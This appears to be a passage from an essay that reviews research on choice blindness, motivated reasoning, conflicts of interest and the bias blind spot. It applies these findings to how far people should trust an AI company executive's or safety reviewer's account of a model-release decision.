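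*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar experiment from the last weeks of Sweden's 2010 election campaign. While a voter filled in a survey on 12 issues that divided the left from the right, the experimenter secretly filled in another that favoured the other side and stuck it over the voter's answers. The voter explained some of the new answers and helped to add up the score. In 92 percent of cases, the voter endorsed a score that put them in the opposing camp.

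*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) describes a survey taken on a tablet that moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to read out and confirm their answers, while the other half also had to give reasons. Everyone rated the same issues again a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

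| | People with altered answers | Altered answers they corrected | When researchers measured later opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues, moral opinions | 160 | 41% at once, 47% in all | Not measured |
| Hall and colleagues, Swedish election | 113 | 22% | Immediately |
| Strandberg and colleagues, first experiment | 140 | 48% | Minutes and a week later |
| Strandberg and colleagues, second experiment | 232 | 50% | Minutes and a week later |

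The Swedish voters' intentions moved an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale towards the false score, compared with less than 2 points among 47 voters whose answers were not altered. A tenth of the voters with altered answers switched sides, and another 19 percent went from supporting one side to being undecided. The study's most quoted figure, 48 percent open to switching, also includes people who were undecided from the start. The effect may not be general, since Rieznik and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, altered people's political answers in Argentina and found no change in how they intended to vote.

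The experiments by Strandberg and colleagues are the best evidence that a false answer can have a lasting effect. A week later, people's opinions were still on the opposite side of the scale from their original answers for 41 percent of the altered answers they had accepted in the first experiment, and 47 percent in the second. For unaltered answers, the figures were 12 and 17 percent. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because people tended to accept alterations to opinions they were less sure of, and these may have been more likely to drift anyway. It is fairer to count all the altered answers, including those that people corrected. On that basis, a single wrong mark on a screen had a modest effect, shifting opinions by about 13 points out of 100 within minutes and about 5 after a week in the first experiment, and by about 12 and 7 in the second.

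Giving reasons seemed to increase the change. Among people who accepted an altered answer, those who had explained it moved about 10 points further than those who had only confirmed it. This result is less certain, because the difference was not statistically significant in either experiment once the corrected answers were included, and people who talked for longer did not move further. But if it is right, an executive who has explained a release to her board, staff and several journalists may believe her explanation more than she did at first, without learning anything new about why she made the decision.

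The researchers favour self-interpretation as the explanation. *Depolarizing American voters*, a later choice blindness study by some of the same group, suggests that people treat their survey answers as behaviour to be interpreted, and infer what their reasons must have been. Hall and colleagues raise a more flattering possibility in their study of moral opinions. On a hard question such as surveillance, a thoughtful person can see good arguments on both sides and state the other side's case. But that person would still be wrong to say that the other side's arguments had led to the original answer.

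### What people noticed and did not mention

In all of these studies, the researchers relied mainly on participants to report any swaps they noticed. Someone who noticed a swap and kept quiet would look the same as someone who had missed it. Johansson and colleagues did ask about suspicions afterwards, but they let only those who said they had noticed something look through the pictures for swaps.

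Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested how much difference silence makes, in two experiments with 64 people in total. Each person chose between pictures on a screen 30 times. On eight of those times, the computer then showed the rejected picture for five seconds while a camera measured the person's pupil size. The person then had to explain the choice. At the end, the researchers revealed the trick, showed everyone a sheet with all the pairs and asked which pictures had been swapped.

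| | Colour photographs (41 people) | Black-and-white faces (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at once | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps identified afterwards | 83% (115 of 138) | 29% (20 of 68) |
| Swaps reported at once and also identified afterwards | 86% | 53% |

With photographs, people apparently noticed most of the swaps they did not mention. Many gave ordinary reasons for saying nothing, such as thinking they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had made a mistake. Nine of the ten people who never reported a swap said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

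However, people who identify a swap after learning about the trick may not have noticed it at the time. Suppose a woman remembers describing a photograph of a harbour, and now sees it on the sheet beside a photograph of a mountain that she clearly prefers. Knowing that some pictures were swapped, she can work out that this was probably one of them, even if nothing seemed wrong earlier. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that such inferences and ordinary lapses of memory may affect the results. People in the photograph experiment wrongly picked only about 3 percent of the unswapped pictures, so they were not choosing at random, but people who inferred the swaps correctly would also make few mistakes.

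The face experiment shows how much a debriefing can change people's answers. Before it, 11 of the 20 people who answered a general question about the experiment mentioned the swaps. Afterwards, all 22 who answered said they had noticed them. Some may have said nothing at first because they thought the swaps were intentional, but others may have realised only when they were told. In the later test, people who had objected aloud to a swapped face failed to pick it out almost half the time, so the 29 percent probably understates what they had noticed without saying so.

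Answers from before the debriefing are harder to dismiss. In the photograph experiment, before explaining the trick, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed anything special. Of the 41 people, 30 mentioned the swaps, including some who had never objected during the experiment.

The pupil measurements also suggest that people's reports were incomplete. Pupils widen when a person is surprised, and in both experiments they widened more after unreported swaps than after ordinary pictures. This shows that the brain registered something unusual, but not that the person was aware of it. An earlier study by the choice blindness group found the same widening and attributed it to mental effort. For swaps that people neither reported nor identified later, the widening was statistically clear with faces but not with photographs, where there were only 16 usable measurements.

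Reluctance to speak cannot explain every unreported swap. Vogel found that people still miss swaps when researchers tell them to watch for them, and people given that instruction have no reason to keep quiet. Johansson and colleagues had expected most people to spot the swaps immediately under those conditions. Grassi and colleagues also used eight swaps, compared with three in the original study, which gave people more chances to notice. Only 10 of their 41 participants reported the first swap. Their experiments did not involve an experimenter switching physical cards by hand, and they accept that their results may not fully apply to studies that used sleight of hand.

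The original figure of 13 percent is probably far too low an estimate of what people can notice about their own choices, particularly when the pictures are easy to remember. Choice blindness is real, but it is much less common than the older studies suggested.

This makes introspection look more reliable, but not the reasons people give. Of the ten people in the photograph experiment who reported nothing, eight said that they had given reasons for pictures they had not chosen. One of them was visibly surprised by the first two swaps but still explained why they had picked the picture on the screen. Unlike P.S., these people were not confabulating. They knew that something was wrong and went along with what the situation seemed to require. A listener would still have heard a plausible explanation of a choice the speaker had never made, just as with someone who had missed the swap.

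A fluent, sincere-sounding reason is weak evidence of what caused a decision. The reason may well be true, since outside the laboratory people usually get what they chose and often remember why. But people can sound much the same whether they remember the cause, have inferred it, or are just being cooperative. The executive's listeners should therefore give her explanation little extra trust for being well put.

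### Objecting to someone who seems competent

Some people may notice a mistake and not mention it, so it matters what makes them speak up. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) suspected that people trust researchers not to make mistakes, and so doubt themselves. They tested this in three experiments in which participants chose between two faces on a computer. Participants explained each choice by clicking a button, and could click another to say they had chosen, or actually preferred, the other face.

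In the first experiment, 77 students worked through 15 pairs, three of them with swaps. For two of the three groups, a fake Windows error interrupted the task after the first swap, and an actor playing the researcher came to fix it. He was confident and capable with one group, but admitted to the other that he didn't really know how to deal with the problem. At the next swap, 44 percent of those who had met the incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11 percent of those who had met the competent one and 13 percent of those who weren't interrupted. By the last swap, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

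The second experiment had only 41 participants. The actor pretended to be another participant in the waiting room and either praised the laboratory or criticized it. Among those who heard criticism, 25 percent reported the first swap, while nobody who heard praise did. In the third experiment, 442 people took part online after reading a welcome message that made the research team sound experienced, inexperienced or neither. The message had a similar but smaller effect on how often people reported the first swap. In both experiments the effect soon faded.

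Doubting the researchers might have made people look more carefully, or it might have made them readier to say that something was wrong. There is some evidence for the second explanation, because in the last two experiments people with less faith in the researchers were also slightly more likely to report a swap when there hadn't been one. Marchant and colleagues think low expectations mainly made a mistake seem more likely, but they can't rule out that low expectations also made it easier to object. Even so, most people in every group reported nothing, although they only had to click a button and those online had no researcher in the room to offend. Embarrassment is therefore probably not the only reason people stayed silent.

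Committees create many opportunities for people to give reasons that weren't their own. Suppose a respected chair sums up a meeting of safety reviewers by saying they all found a model's risks acceptable because of a new filter. One reviewer had agreed for a different reason and had doubts about the filter. She may assume she has misremembered the discussion or that the chair knows something she doesn't, or she may decide the point isn't worth an argument. If the board later asks her why she approved the model, she may well give the filter as her reason.

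None of these experiments involved a committee, and a reviewer has more at stake than a student looking at photographs. That might make her quicker to object, or it might make her slower if the chair can affect her career. Either way, the board should not treat her silence during the summary as confirmation that it was accurate. It should be especially careful when everyone in the room thinks highly of the chair, because a reviewer is then most likely to conclude that the mistake is her own.

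## How a stake in the outcome changes judgement without being noticed

The executive's listeners can't learn much from how well she explains her decision, but they can usually find out what she stood to gain from it. Perhaps her shares would rise with the launch, or a rival was about to release a similar model. Having a stake doesn't prove that she was wrong to approve the release. To decide how much her stake should worry them, her listeners need to know how, and how much, a stake can affect an honest person's judgement.

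### Reasoning towards a preferred conclusion

Motivated reasoning is reasoning biased towards what the reasoner wants to be true. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) explains how this can happen to someone who is trying to be fair. She distinguishes wanting the right answer from wanting a particular answer. People who want a particular answer still look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accept the answer only if they find one. They don't notice that their wish has influenced the search.

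Much of the search for evidence happens in memory. In experiments by Kunda and two colleagues, some people came to think that introversion was desirable, and others that extraversion was. The first group recalled more occasions when they had been introverted than the second, and recalled them faster. An executive who hopes that a model is ready may find it similarly easy to recall past warnings that came to nothing. She would be remembering real events, so she could feel that she had been thorough.

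People also apply uneven standards of proof. Moore and colleagues, in their 2006 paper on auditors, write that people who cannot ignore unwelcome evidence often examine it more critically. This can do harm even when each check is reasonable and nobody hides a result. Suppose a safety test catches a dangerous model 80 percent of the time. A company accepts every pass but repeats every failed test in case something went wrong, and believes the failure only if the model fails again. If the two runs are independent, the company now catches only 64 percent of dangerous models (0.8 × 0.8) and misses 36 percent instead of 20 percent.

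A wish can shift someone's judgement only so far, because they still have to justify the conclusion to themselves. Extraverts who had learned to value introversion rated themselves less extraverted than they otherwise would have, but still much more extraverted than introverts rated themselves. Kunda also cites an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, in which people who had told someone that a boring task was very enjoyable and exciting later rated it at only 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5. People who had not praised the task rated it at about −0.45.

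Vague standards leave more room for a stake to affect judgement. People are especially likely to think themselves above average on traits they can define in several ways, and less likely when researchers give them a specific definition. A stake should therefore affect people's judgement of whether a model's risks are "acceptable" more than their judgement of whether it passed 95 of 100 tests.

Critics once argued that all such findings had a simpler explanation, in which people might reach flattering conclusions because these fit what they already believed, not because they wanted them to be true. Kunda replies with research on people who have acted against their own opinions. They tend to change their opinions to match what they did, but only if acting that way made them uneasy and they could not blame the unease on something else. If they were calmly inferring their opinions from their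 behaviour, they would not need to feel uneasy. This is good evidence of a motive in those experiments, but the simpler explanation could still hold in others.

People who care about the truth can still be biased by wanting a particular answer. In one experiment, people watched a taped discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person and remembered more about them, but also rated their personality more favourably. Kunda suggests they wanted both to know what their date was like and to find that the date was nice. Similarly, an executive might read a safety report closely because she sincerely wants to know whether the model is dangerous, and still come away too reassured.

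### Separating what people say from what they believe

Nobody can observe the judgement that a particular person would have reached with a different stake. But researchers can give many people the same evidence and assign their stakes at random. If J(*e*, *s*) is again the judgement that a person reaches on evidence *e* with stake *s*, then

average J(*e*, *s*) − average J(*e*, *s*′)

estimates how much the difference in stakes changes people's judgement on average.

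Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, who also worked on the 2006 paper, made this comparison with 139 professional auditors from one of the largest US accounting firms. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010) reports the results. Each auditor read five cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half the auditors were asked to imagine that the company in each case had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outsider thinking of investing in it. The first group approved the company's accounts 29 percent of the time and the second group 21 percent, which is about two extra approvals for every five auditors.

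The effect is modest. The paper reports no significant difference in the auditors' own views of the correct accounting, although the test statistic it prints would make the difference narrowly significant. Every auditor had a client, so some of the gap may reflect extra caution on behalf of the investor. On the other hand, the auditors had reason to be on their guard. They had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which had audited Enron, after the firm was convicted and closed, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

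The auditors might also have favoured their client knowingly, because they thought that was the job. Researchers can test whether people believe their slanted judgements by paying them for accuracy and keeping their answers hidden from their own side. Someone who was only saying what suited her side should then stop. If her answer is still slanted, she probably believes it.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman did this in two further experiments, each with 112 people in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The agents first gave advice on the price, which the buyer and seller both saw. They then gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see. For this, they were asked to be as impartial as they could, and they earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation of $14 million.

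| Agents' average figures, in millions of dollars | Buyer's agents | Seller's agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent experiment: most the buyer should pay | 12.60 | 20.00 | 7.40 |
| First agent experiment: least the seller should accept | 9.40 | 16.20 | 6.80 |
| First agent experiment: private valuation | 9.84 | 17.60 | 7.76 |
| Second agent experiment: most the buyer should pay | 12.20 | 21.36 | 9.16 |
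| Second agent experiment: least the seller should accept | 9.24 | 14.86 | 5.62 |
| Second agent experiment: private valuation | 11.27 | 16.49 | 5.22 |

If the agents had been exaggerating on purpose, the two sides should have come much closer together in private. In the first of these experiments they were just as far apart, and in the second only somewhat closer. Most of the slant apparently reflected what they believed.

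The agents realised that their roles had influenced them, but underestimated how much. Their own estimates imply that the roles had moved the two sides' private valuations about $1 million apart in the first experiment and $1.75 million in the second, but the actual differences were $7.76 million and $5.22 million. A person can therefore admit to a conflict of interest, try to allow for it, and still correct far too little.

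The researchers expected larger financial stakes and closer relationships to increase the slant, but found no significant effect of either. In the first experiment, some agents received a fixed fee, some a payment that depended on the sale price, and some the chance of future business from their client. In the second, all received a fixed fee, but some never met their client, some sat beside them, and some also chatted with them for a few minutes first. Agents who never met their client leaned towards them by an average of $1.39 million, compared with $3.52 million for the rest, but this difference could have been due to chance.

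Money may still make a difference. Each experiment divided 56 agents among six groups, so it could have detected only large effects, and the sums involved were a few dollars. But the results do show that people can be biased without being paid to be. Agents on a fixed fee favoured their client even though they gained nothing by it and lost the bonus if they favoured the client too much.

### Litigants and advocates

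People in a lawsuit have an obvious stake, and researchers can ask them to predict something definite, the judge's decision. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the same 27 pages of testimony about a motorcyclist who was suing a car driver for $100,000. A judge had read the same material and decided an award. Each person predicted the award before negotiating a settlement, and earned a dollar for coming within $5,000 of it, according to Autor's lecture notes on the study, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006).

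Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the file, and others only after making their predictions. Those who knew their side from the start had more trouble reaching a settlement. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found largely the same result. Kunda describes a similar effect of timing. People who expect to justify their judgement to others are often less biased, but only if they learn of this requirement before they see the evidence. An executive who learns of her bonus after reading the test results should therefore judge them with less bias than one who knew about it all along.

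Across this series of experiments, the plaintiffs' predictions were on average almost twice the defendants'. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested one explanation with 98 business students. In the ordinary version, plaintiffs predicted an award $21,783 higher than defendants did, and 35 percent of pairs failed to settle. When students first had to list the weaknesses of their own case, the gap was only $4,676, and 4 percent of pairs failed to settle. Both groups had read the same file, so the students who made no list probably had the unfavourable facts too but had given them little thought.

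The litigants made their predictions just before negotiating, when they still had something to gain from a favourable view of the case. Advocates can become biased without any such stake. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) describes a classroom version of a Supreme Court insider-trading case, in which 391 law students took part. Most of them had learned their role that day. In an anonymous survey afterwards, over 50 percent of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than 20 percent of those who had argued against it. Students who had played the judge were in between. In the last two classes, half the students saw a reminder to answer as a "neutral, sober observer", but it had no detectable effect.

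Paying advocates more for accuracy doesn't seem to remove their bias either. Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, had 149 students spend 20 minutes outlining a speech for the prosecution or the defence in a theft case. The students then earned €5 if they correctly predicted how real judges had decided it. Sixty-four percent of the prosecutors predicted a conviction, compared with 50 percent of the defenders. When the researchers instead offered another 92 students a one-in-ten chance of €100 for a correct prediction, the figures were 56 and 40 percent. These students took almost twice as long to answer, so they were probably trying harder. The second result is weaker evidence because the difference was only marginally significant.

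Engel and Glöckner also recorded which pieces of evidence the students looked at again while writing. The bias was explained by how much weight students gave the evidence, not by which pieces they looked at. By the end, prosecutors found the evidence for innocence much less convincing than they had found similar evidence in everyday stories before the case, and defenders found the evidence for guilt less convincing. In both experiments, the students who took longer than average to make their prediction showed no clear bias. Thinking for longer might have reduced their bias, or people who were less biased to begin with might have found the question harder.

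Engel and Glöckner doubt that a motive caused this bias. By the time the students made their predictions, they had nothing to gain from being wrong. The researchers think people build a coherent story from the evidence and then downgrade whatever doesn't fit, whether or not they want the story to be true. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" for the same reason.

But a motive could have affected the students' judgement earlier, while they were writing. Engel and Glöckner themselves cite experiments in which people assigned to a side began to want it to win. The two explanations lead to much the same practical advice. An executive who sells her shares the day before a release decision may still hold the view of the evidence that she formed while she owned them.

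### Experts hired by one side

Courts often rely on psychologists and psychiatrists to judge how dangerous an offender is. In real trials, these experts tend to give scores that favour the side that hired them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) point out in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that this could be because lawyers choose experts who already lean their way. Only randomly assigning experts to sides can show whether being hired changes their opinions.

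Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues set up a fake consulting job for their 2013 study, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders on two widely used tests, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, each expert spent 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to represent one side, and only four saw through the deception.

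Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without bias.

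The effect was larger on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which requires more judgement, than on a test based mainly on facts such as past convictions. The researchers compared the checklist scores in every possible pairing of a prosecution expert with a defence expert. Pacific Standard reports that the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29 percent of pairings, whereas ordinary error should produce such a gap in fewer than 3 percent.

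The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* makes clear that not every expert gave biased scores. No one could tell from a single score whether the expert was biased, because a psychiatrist who scored an offender high for the prosecution might have given the same score for the defence. An AI company that hires an evaluator should expect the same difficulty. A record of favourable reports may mean that the evaluator favours its clients, or that the models were safe.

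The experiment did not pay the experts for accuracy, so some may have knowingly tried to please the client. A related study by Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter suggests that there is a limit to how far experts will favour their side. McAuliff and Arter asked 100 specialists in witness reliability to review a police interview with a five-year-old girl on behalf of either side. Palo Alto University's summary, *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, reports that the points the experts planned to raise in court favoured their side only when the interview was not obviously flawed, although its title implies otherwise. Their ratings of the interview's quality and the girl's accuracy did not differ significantly by side, whether or not the interview was obviously flawed.

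Kunda's account would predict this. When an interviewer has plainly suggested answers to a child, an expert can't easily justify ignoring it. The risk of bias is greatest when the evidence is mixed, which is also when people most need an expert. A company is unlikely to persuade an honest evaluator that a model that failed every test is safe, but it may get a more favourable report on a model with ambiguous results.

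### Moral seduction

The experiments lasted an hour or two, but auditors may work with the same client for years. Moore and colleagues use the term "moral seduction" for the way pressure gradually builds on professionals to slant their conclusions, mostly without their realising it. They suggest something like this may help explain why Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts.

In their example, an auditor lets a client keep an accounting practice that is barely within the rules. The next year the client slightly breaks the rules. Objecting would raise doubts about last year's approval, so the auditor overlooks it. In the third year he approves a clear violation because he would otherwise have to admit two earlier mistakes, and he hopes the client will correct the problem before the next audit. By the fourth year, he and the client are covering up what they have done.

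At each stage, being honest would certainly and immediately hurt him, for example through lost income or the disappointment of people he works with every day. Going along would only risk a penalty later. People often take a risk to avoid a certain loss, even when they could end up losing more.

In the first year, the auditor could sincerely say that the client had not influenced him, but by the fourth he would be lying. His sincerity would therefore be least informative when the problem was still easy to fix. A safety reviewer could begin the same way, by accepting a slightly incomplete set of tests before one release. If she insists on the full set next time, her colleagues may ask why she didn't need it before.

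Economists have usually treated an auditor's independence as a choice, and many would expect auditors to protect it because accounting firms have reputations to lose and investors can sue them. Moore and colleagues reply that these threats are distant and uncertain and mostly affect the firm, while an individual partner's career may depend on keeping one client happy. Some researchers studying real audits have found that auditors who earned high consulting fees from a client were biased, but others dispute this.

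The theory is also difficult to test on individual cases. At US Securities and Exchange Commission hearings in 2000, the industry's representatives said there was no evidence that consulting work had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues answer that auditors unaware of their bias won't write incriminating emails about it. They compare the problem to proving that smoking caused a particular person's lung cancer. The comparison is fair, but researchers showed that smoking causes cancer by comparing large numbers of people. The four-year story is a hypothesis, and no experiment described here followed anyone long enough to test it.

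Three of the same researchers later tested one part of the theory and found little support for it. The 2006 paper argues that people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. That would be a serious weakness in auditing, because auditors mainly approve or reject their clients' figures. In the 2010 study, some auditors judged the company's accounts first, while others first worked out the correct accounting themselves. The order made no significant difference, but the test was weak because every auditor did both.

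### Why people might believe their own case

Biased beliefs can be expensive. In the lawsuit experiment with business students, the two sides' predictions of the award differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that didn't. Every pair that failed to settle paid the maximum legal fees. It seems strange that people deceive themselves when it costs them so much.

The psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers argued in 2011 that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A liar has to remember the truth while saying something else, and may show signs of strain. Someone who believes the false claim has no such difficulty, and if others discover that it is false, they may forgive it as an honest mistake. On this theory, an executive who wants to persuade her board that a model is safe will be more convincing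 if she has persuaded herself first.

In most experiments, people spot lies only slightly better than they would by guessing, so a liar would seem to have little need for self-deception. Von Hippel and Trivers argued that these experiments make detection unrealistically hard, because the lies rarely matter much to the liar and listeners usually can't ask questions.

Biased beliefs may instead have no purpose. If Engel and Glöckner are right that people downgrade whatever doesn't fit their story, advocates would come to believe their own case even if believing it never helped them persuade anyone. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to compare people who expect to persuade someone with people who have the same stake but no audience. None of the experiments above did this.

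If von Hippel and Trivers are right, listeners should be especially wary of taking sincerity as a sign that a speaker's stake didn't influence their judgement, because the people with the most to gain from persuading others would also gain the most from believing what they say.

### Stakes other than money

Kunda counts any wish about how a piece of reasoning turns out as a motive, including many wishes that would never appear in a list of someone's financial interests.

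These experiments give the most support to loyalty as a source of bias. Agents favoured clients they had just met, even when paid a fixed fee, and law students favoured the side they had argued for in a ten-minute exercise. Someone who works for an AI company on a fixed salary, with no shares, could easily favour the company too.

Past commitments also affect judgement. Research on people who act against their opinions suggests that they change those opinions mainly when they chose freely and could have foreseen a bad result. Kunda argues that they do this because they want to keep seeing themselves as decent and intelligent. An executive who dismissed a warning about an earlier model has a similar reason to believe the warning was unfounded, and perhaps to take less notice of the next one.

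Kunda describes research by Abraham Tesser and his colleagues, who found that people who do worse at something than others like them tend to decide that it matters less to them. A company whose rival does better on a safety test might similarly come to think the test was never very informative.

A sense of mission, like the one Olah described, is harder to assess because none of these experiments tested it. People who join a company to make AI turn out well have reason to want to know whether its models are dangerous. They may also want to believe that the company's success is good for the world, because they have spent years working for it. The people who expected to go on a date were both attentive and biased, and there is no obvious reason idealists would be different. A founder who gave away all her shares would still have this stake, though many people would take the gift as proof that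 she had none.

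## How far to trust a claim to be impartial

A founder who gave away her shares may know that she still has a stake in her company's success, yet say she has examined herself for bias and found none. Courts often rely on statements like this. *Judging Bias*, a study of jury selection, describes how judges ask potential jurors whether they can be fair. A few earlier studies suggest that judges believe those who say yes, even when there are strong reasons to doubt them. Whether to believe the founder depends on how people come to think they are unbiased, and how often they are wrong.

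### Seeing bias in other people

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see oneself as less biased than other people. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, asked 24 Stanford students how strongly they and the average American showed eight common biases, such as letting self-interest shape one's view of the greater good. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75. Stanford students might be less biased than most Americans, so the researchers asked another class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, with averages of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates.

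These were small groups, but the result has held up well. Another team registered its plans in advance and repeated the survey with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. On average, participants rated themselves about one standard deviation less prone to bias than others. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 84 percent rated themselves less biased than the average person.

People tend to keep this opinion of themselves even after they learn about the bias. Pronin and colleagues had 91 students compare themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, including objectivity and selfishness. Overall, 79 of them rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70 to 80 percent of people do this, and said how they thought the most objective measures available would rate them. Only 24 percent of the 79 admitted they had been too generous, while 13 percent said they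 had been too modest.

In the largest of the later samples, only 18 percent of 621 people admitted to rating themselves too favourably. That figure is a little unfair, because it includes people who had not rated themselves above average and so had nothing to admit. Still, both results suggest that the founder could know the research on bias well without applying it to her last decision.

The students also rated their own parents as less biased than the average American, and about as biased as themselves. Employees who vouch for the impartiality of a founder they admire may be underestimating her bias in the same way.

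### Looking inward for signs of bias

Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler attribute the blind spot to the "introspection illusion", the tendency to give too much weight to what one finds by looking inward. When people ask themselves whether they are biased, they search their thoughts for a wish to favour one side. Most biases don't show up there, so people find nothing and conclude that they were fair. They may also remember trying to be fair, which seems to confirm that they were. They can't see into other people's minds, so they judge others by their actions.

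In an earlier experiment by Pronin and colleagues, pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence. The researchers told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the better score thought more highly of the test. The students in these pairs then saw both scores and both opinions of the test. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the influence of their partner's score on their partner's opinion at 4.30, and that of their own score on their own opinion at 3.57. Like the buyers' and sellers' agents in the valuation experiments, they admitted to some influence, but they saw more of it in the other person.

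In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007), Pronin and Kugler studied what people base these judgements on. This time they told everyone who took the test that they had done badly. The test-takers thought aloud about whether the test was any good, rated it, and said how biased their rating was. Observers saw the score and the rating, and half of them also heard a recording of the test-taker's thoughts.

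The observers suspected more bias when a test-taker had been harsher about the test (a correlation of 0.48). The test-takers' views of their own bias had no significant relation to how harsh they had been (0.17). Only 3 of 27 showed any awareness in their recorded thoughts that they might be biased. Observers who heard these thoughts saw just as much bias as those who didn't. When asked, most people in new groups of observers considered the recorded thoughts genuine, so distrust probably doesn't explain why hearing them made no difference.

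The observers could still be wrong about a particular test-taker, because some might have disliked the test for good reasons and the observers could not tell which. But they were at least looking at something that bias would change. The founder who examines herself is in the test-takers' position. If she is honest, her finding makes it unlikely that she knowingly slanted the decision, but it is much weaker evidence against a bias she would not have noticed.

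The feelings people notice when they look inward can also mislead them. Pronin's group told students at a selective university that the university might penalise applicants from the northeastern United States. Students from that region felt irritated by the plan and took their irritation as a sign that they were biased. When the experimenter remarked that the questionnaire's purple paper had been annoying people, they blamed the paper instead and rated themselves as less biased. Yet they opposed the plan no more than students from elsewhere did, and 91 percent of all the students were against it, so there was little sign that their opinion was biased. Similarly, an executive who feels anxious about her shares may be judging a model more fairly than a colleague who feels calm.

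People's answers about their own bias may also depend on whether they are asked before or after they make a judgment. Joyce Ehrlinger and colleagues found that students who had just predicted their own futures were less likely to admit possible bias than students who had only imagined making the predictions. The students who had made predictions could remember trying to be accurate. An executive might therefore be more candid about how her stake could affect her before she reads the safety results than after she has approved the release.

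The illusion can also affect how people treat their critics. Someone who believes she sees the facts as they are may explain other people's disagreement by deciding that they are biased. A founder confident of her own impartiality could then discount the outside critics Olah asked for, because they disagree with her.

### Self-flattery

In a review of the research, Pronin (2006) accepts that people see themselves as less biased than others partly because they dislike thinking of themselves as biased, but argues that other processes contribute too. Her main evidence is that people don't seem to flatter themselves about every fault. In the 2002 study, the students who compared themselves with classmates did not claim to procrastinate less, fear public speaking less, or judge better how long their work would take. If anything, they thought they were slightly worse. The introspection illusion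 would predict this, because people can hardly fail to notice that they are procrastinating.

The larger replication weakens that argument, because its participants did rate themselves as less prone to these faults than others, by about a third of a standard deviation. This gap was still much smaller than the gap for biases, as Pronin's theory predicts, but people apparently also flatter themselves about faults they can easily see.

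The original study also found evidence of self-flattery. Pronin and colleagues surveyed 76 travellers at San Francisco airport about a wider range of biases, and had other people rate how bad each bias looked and how likely someone was to notice it in themselves. The worse a bias looked, the more the travellers claimed to be less prone to it than others (a correlation of 0.70). Their claims were less strongly correlated with how hard a bias was to notice (0.42), and with only 16 biases that correlation could have been due to chance. How bad a bias looked and how hard it was to notice were also correlated, so the survey could not properly separate their effects.

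An experiment can give better evidence by changing how a bias looks without changing the bias. In *Motivated bias blind spot*, Cruz and Mata (2025) gave people descriptions of a bias that stressed either its good outcomes or its bad ones. People who read about the good outcomes showed a smaller blind spot. In a second study, the more desirable people thought a bias was, the smaller their blind spot for it. Praising a bias should not change how easily people can notice it in themselves, so this is good evidence that self-flattery plays a part.

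In these studies, people flattered themselves a lot about embarrassing biases but little or not at all about others, so a claim to be free of self-interest probably deserves more doubt than a claim to be punctual. *The optics of introspection*, a theoretical paper, goes further than these results support by treating self-flattery as a constant upward bias in everything people judge about themselves. If that were right, a listener could mark every self-assessment down by the same amount.

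An experiment by Pronin and Kugler also supports the introspection illusion. They had some students read an article about how poorly introspection reveals the causes of behaviour, who then showed no blind spot. These students may have been as biased as before, since the experiment measured only what they thought of themselves.

Both explanations can be true, and both give reason to doubt the founder's claim. A bias towards her own company would be hard for her to notice and unpleasant to admit.

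### Biases people approve of

Both explanations assume that people would rather not be biased. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found an exception. They count a belief as biased if it depends on anything other than its accuracy, including whether it would be morally good to hold it. In their first two studies, 347 people considered questions such as whether God exists or whether genetically modified food is safe. They sometimes believed what they thought was morally good to believe, even when they said they lacked the evidence.

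In later studies, Cusimano and Lombrozo gave people moral reasons to favour a conclusion, such as that believing it would be more respectful to someone. People noticed that these reasons had influenced them and thought they ought to reason this way. They did not show the usual blind spot, since they attributed no more of this bias to others than to themselves.

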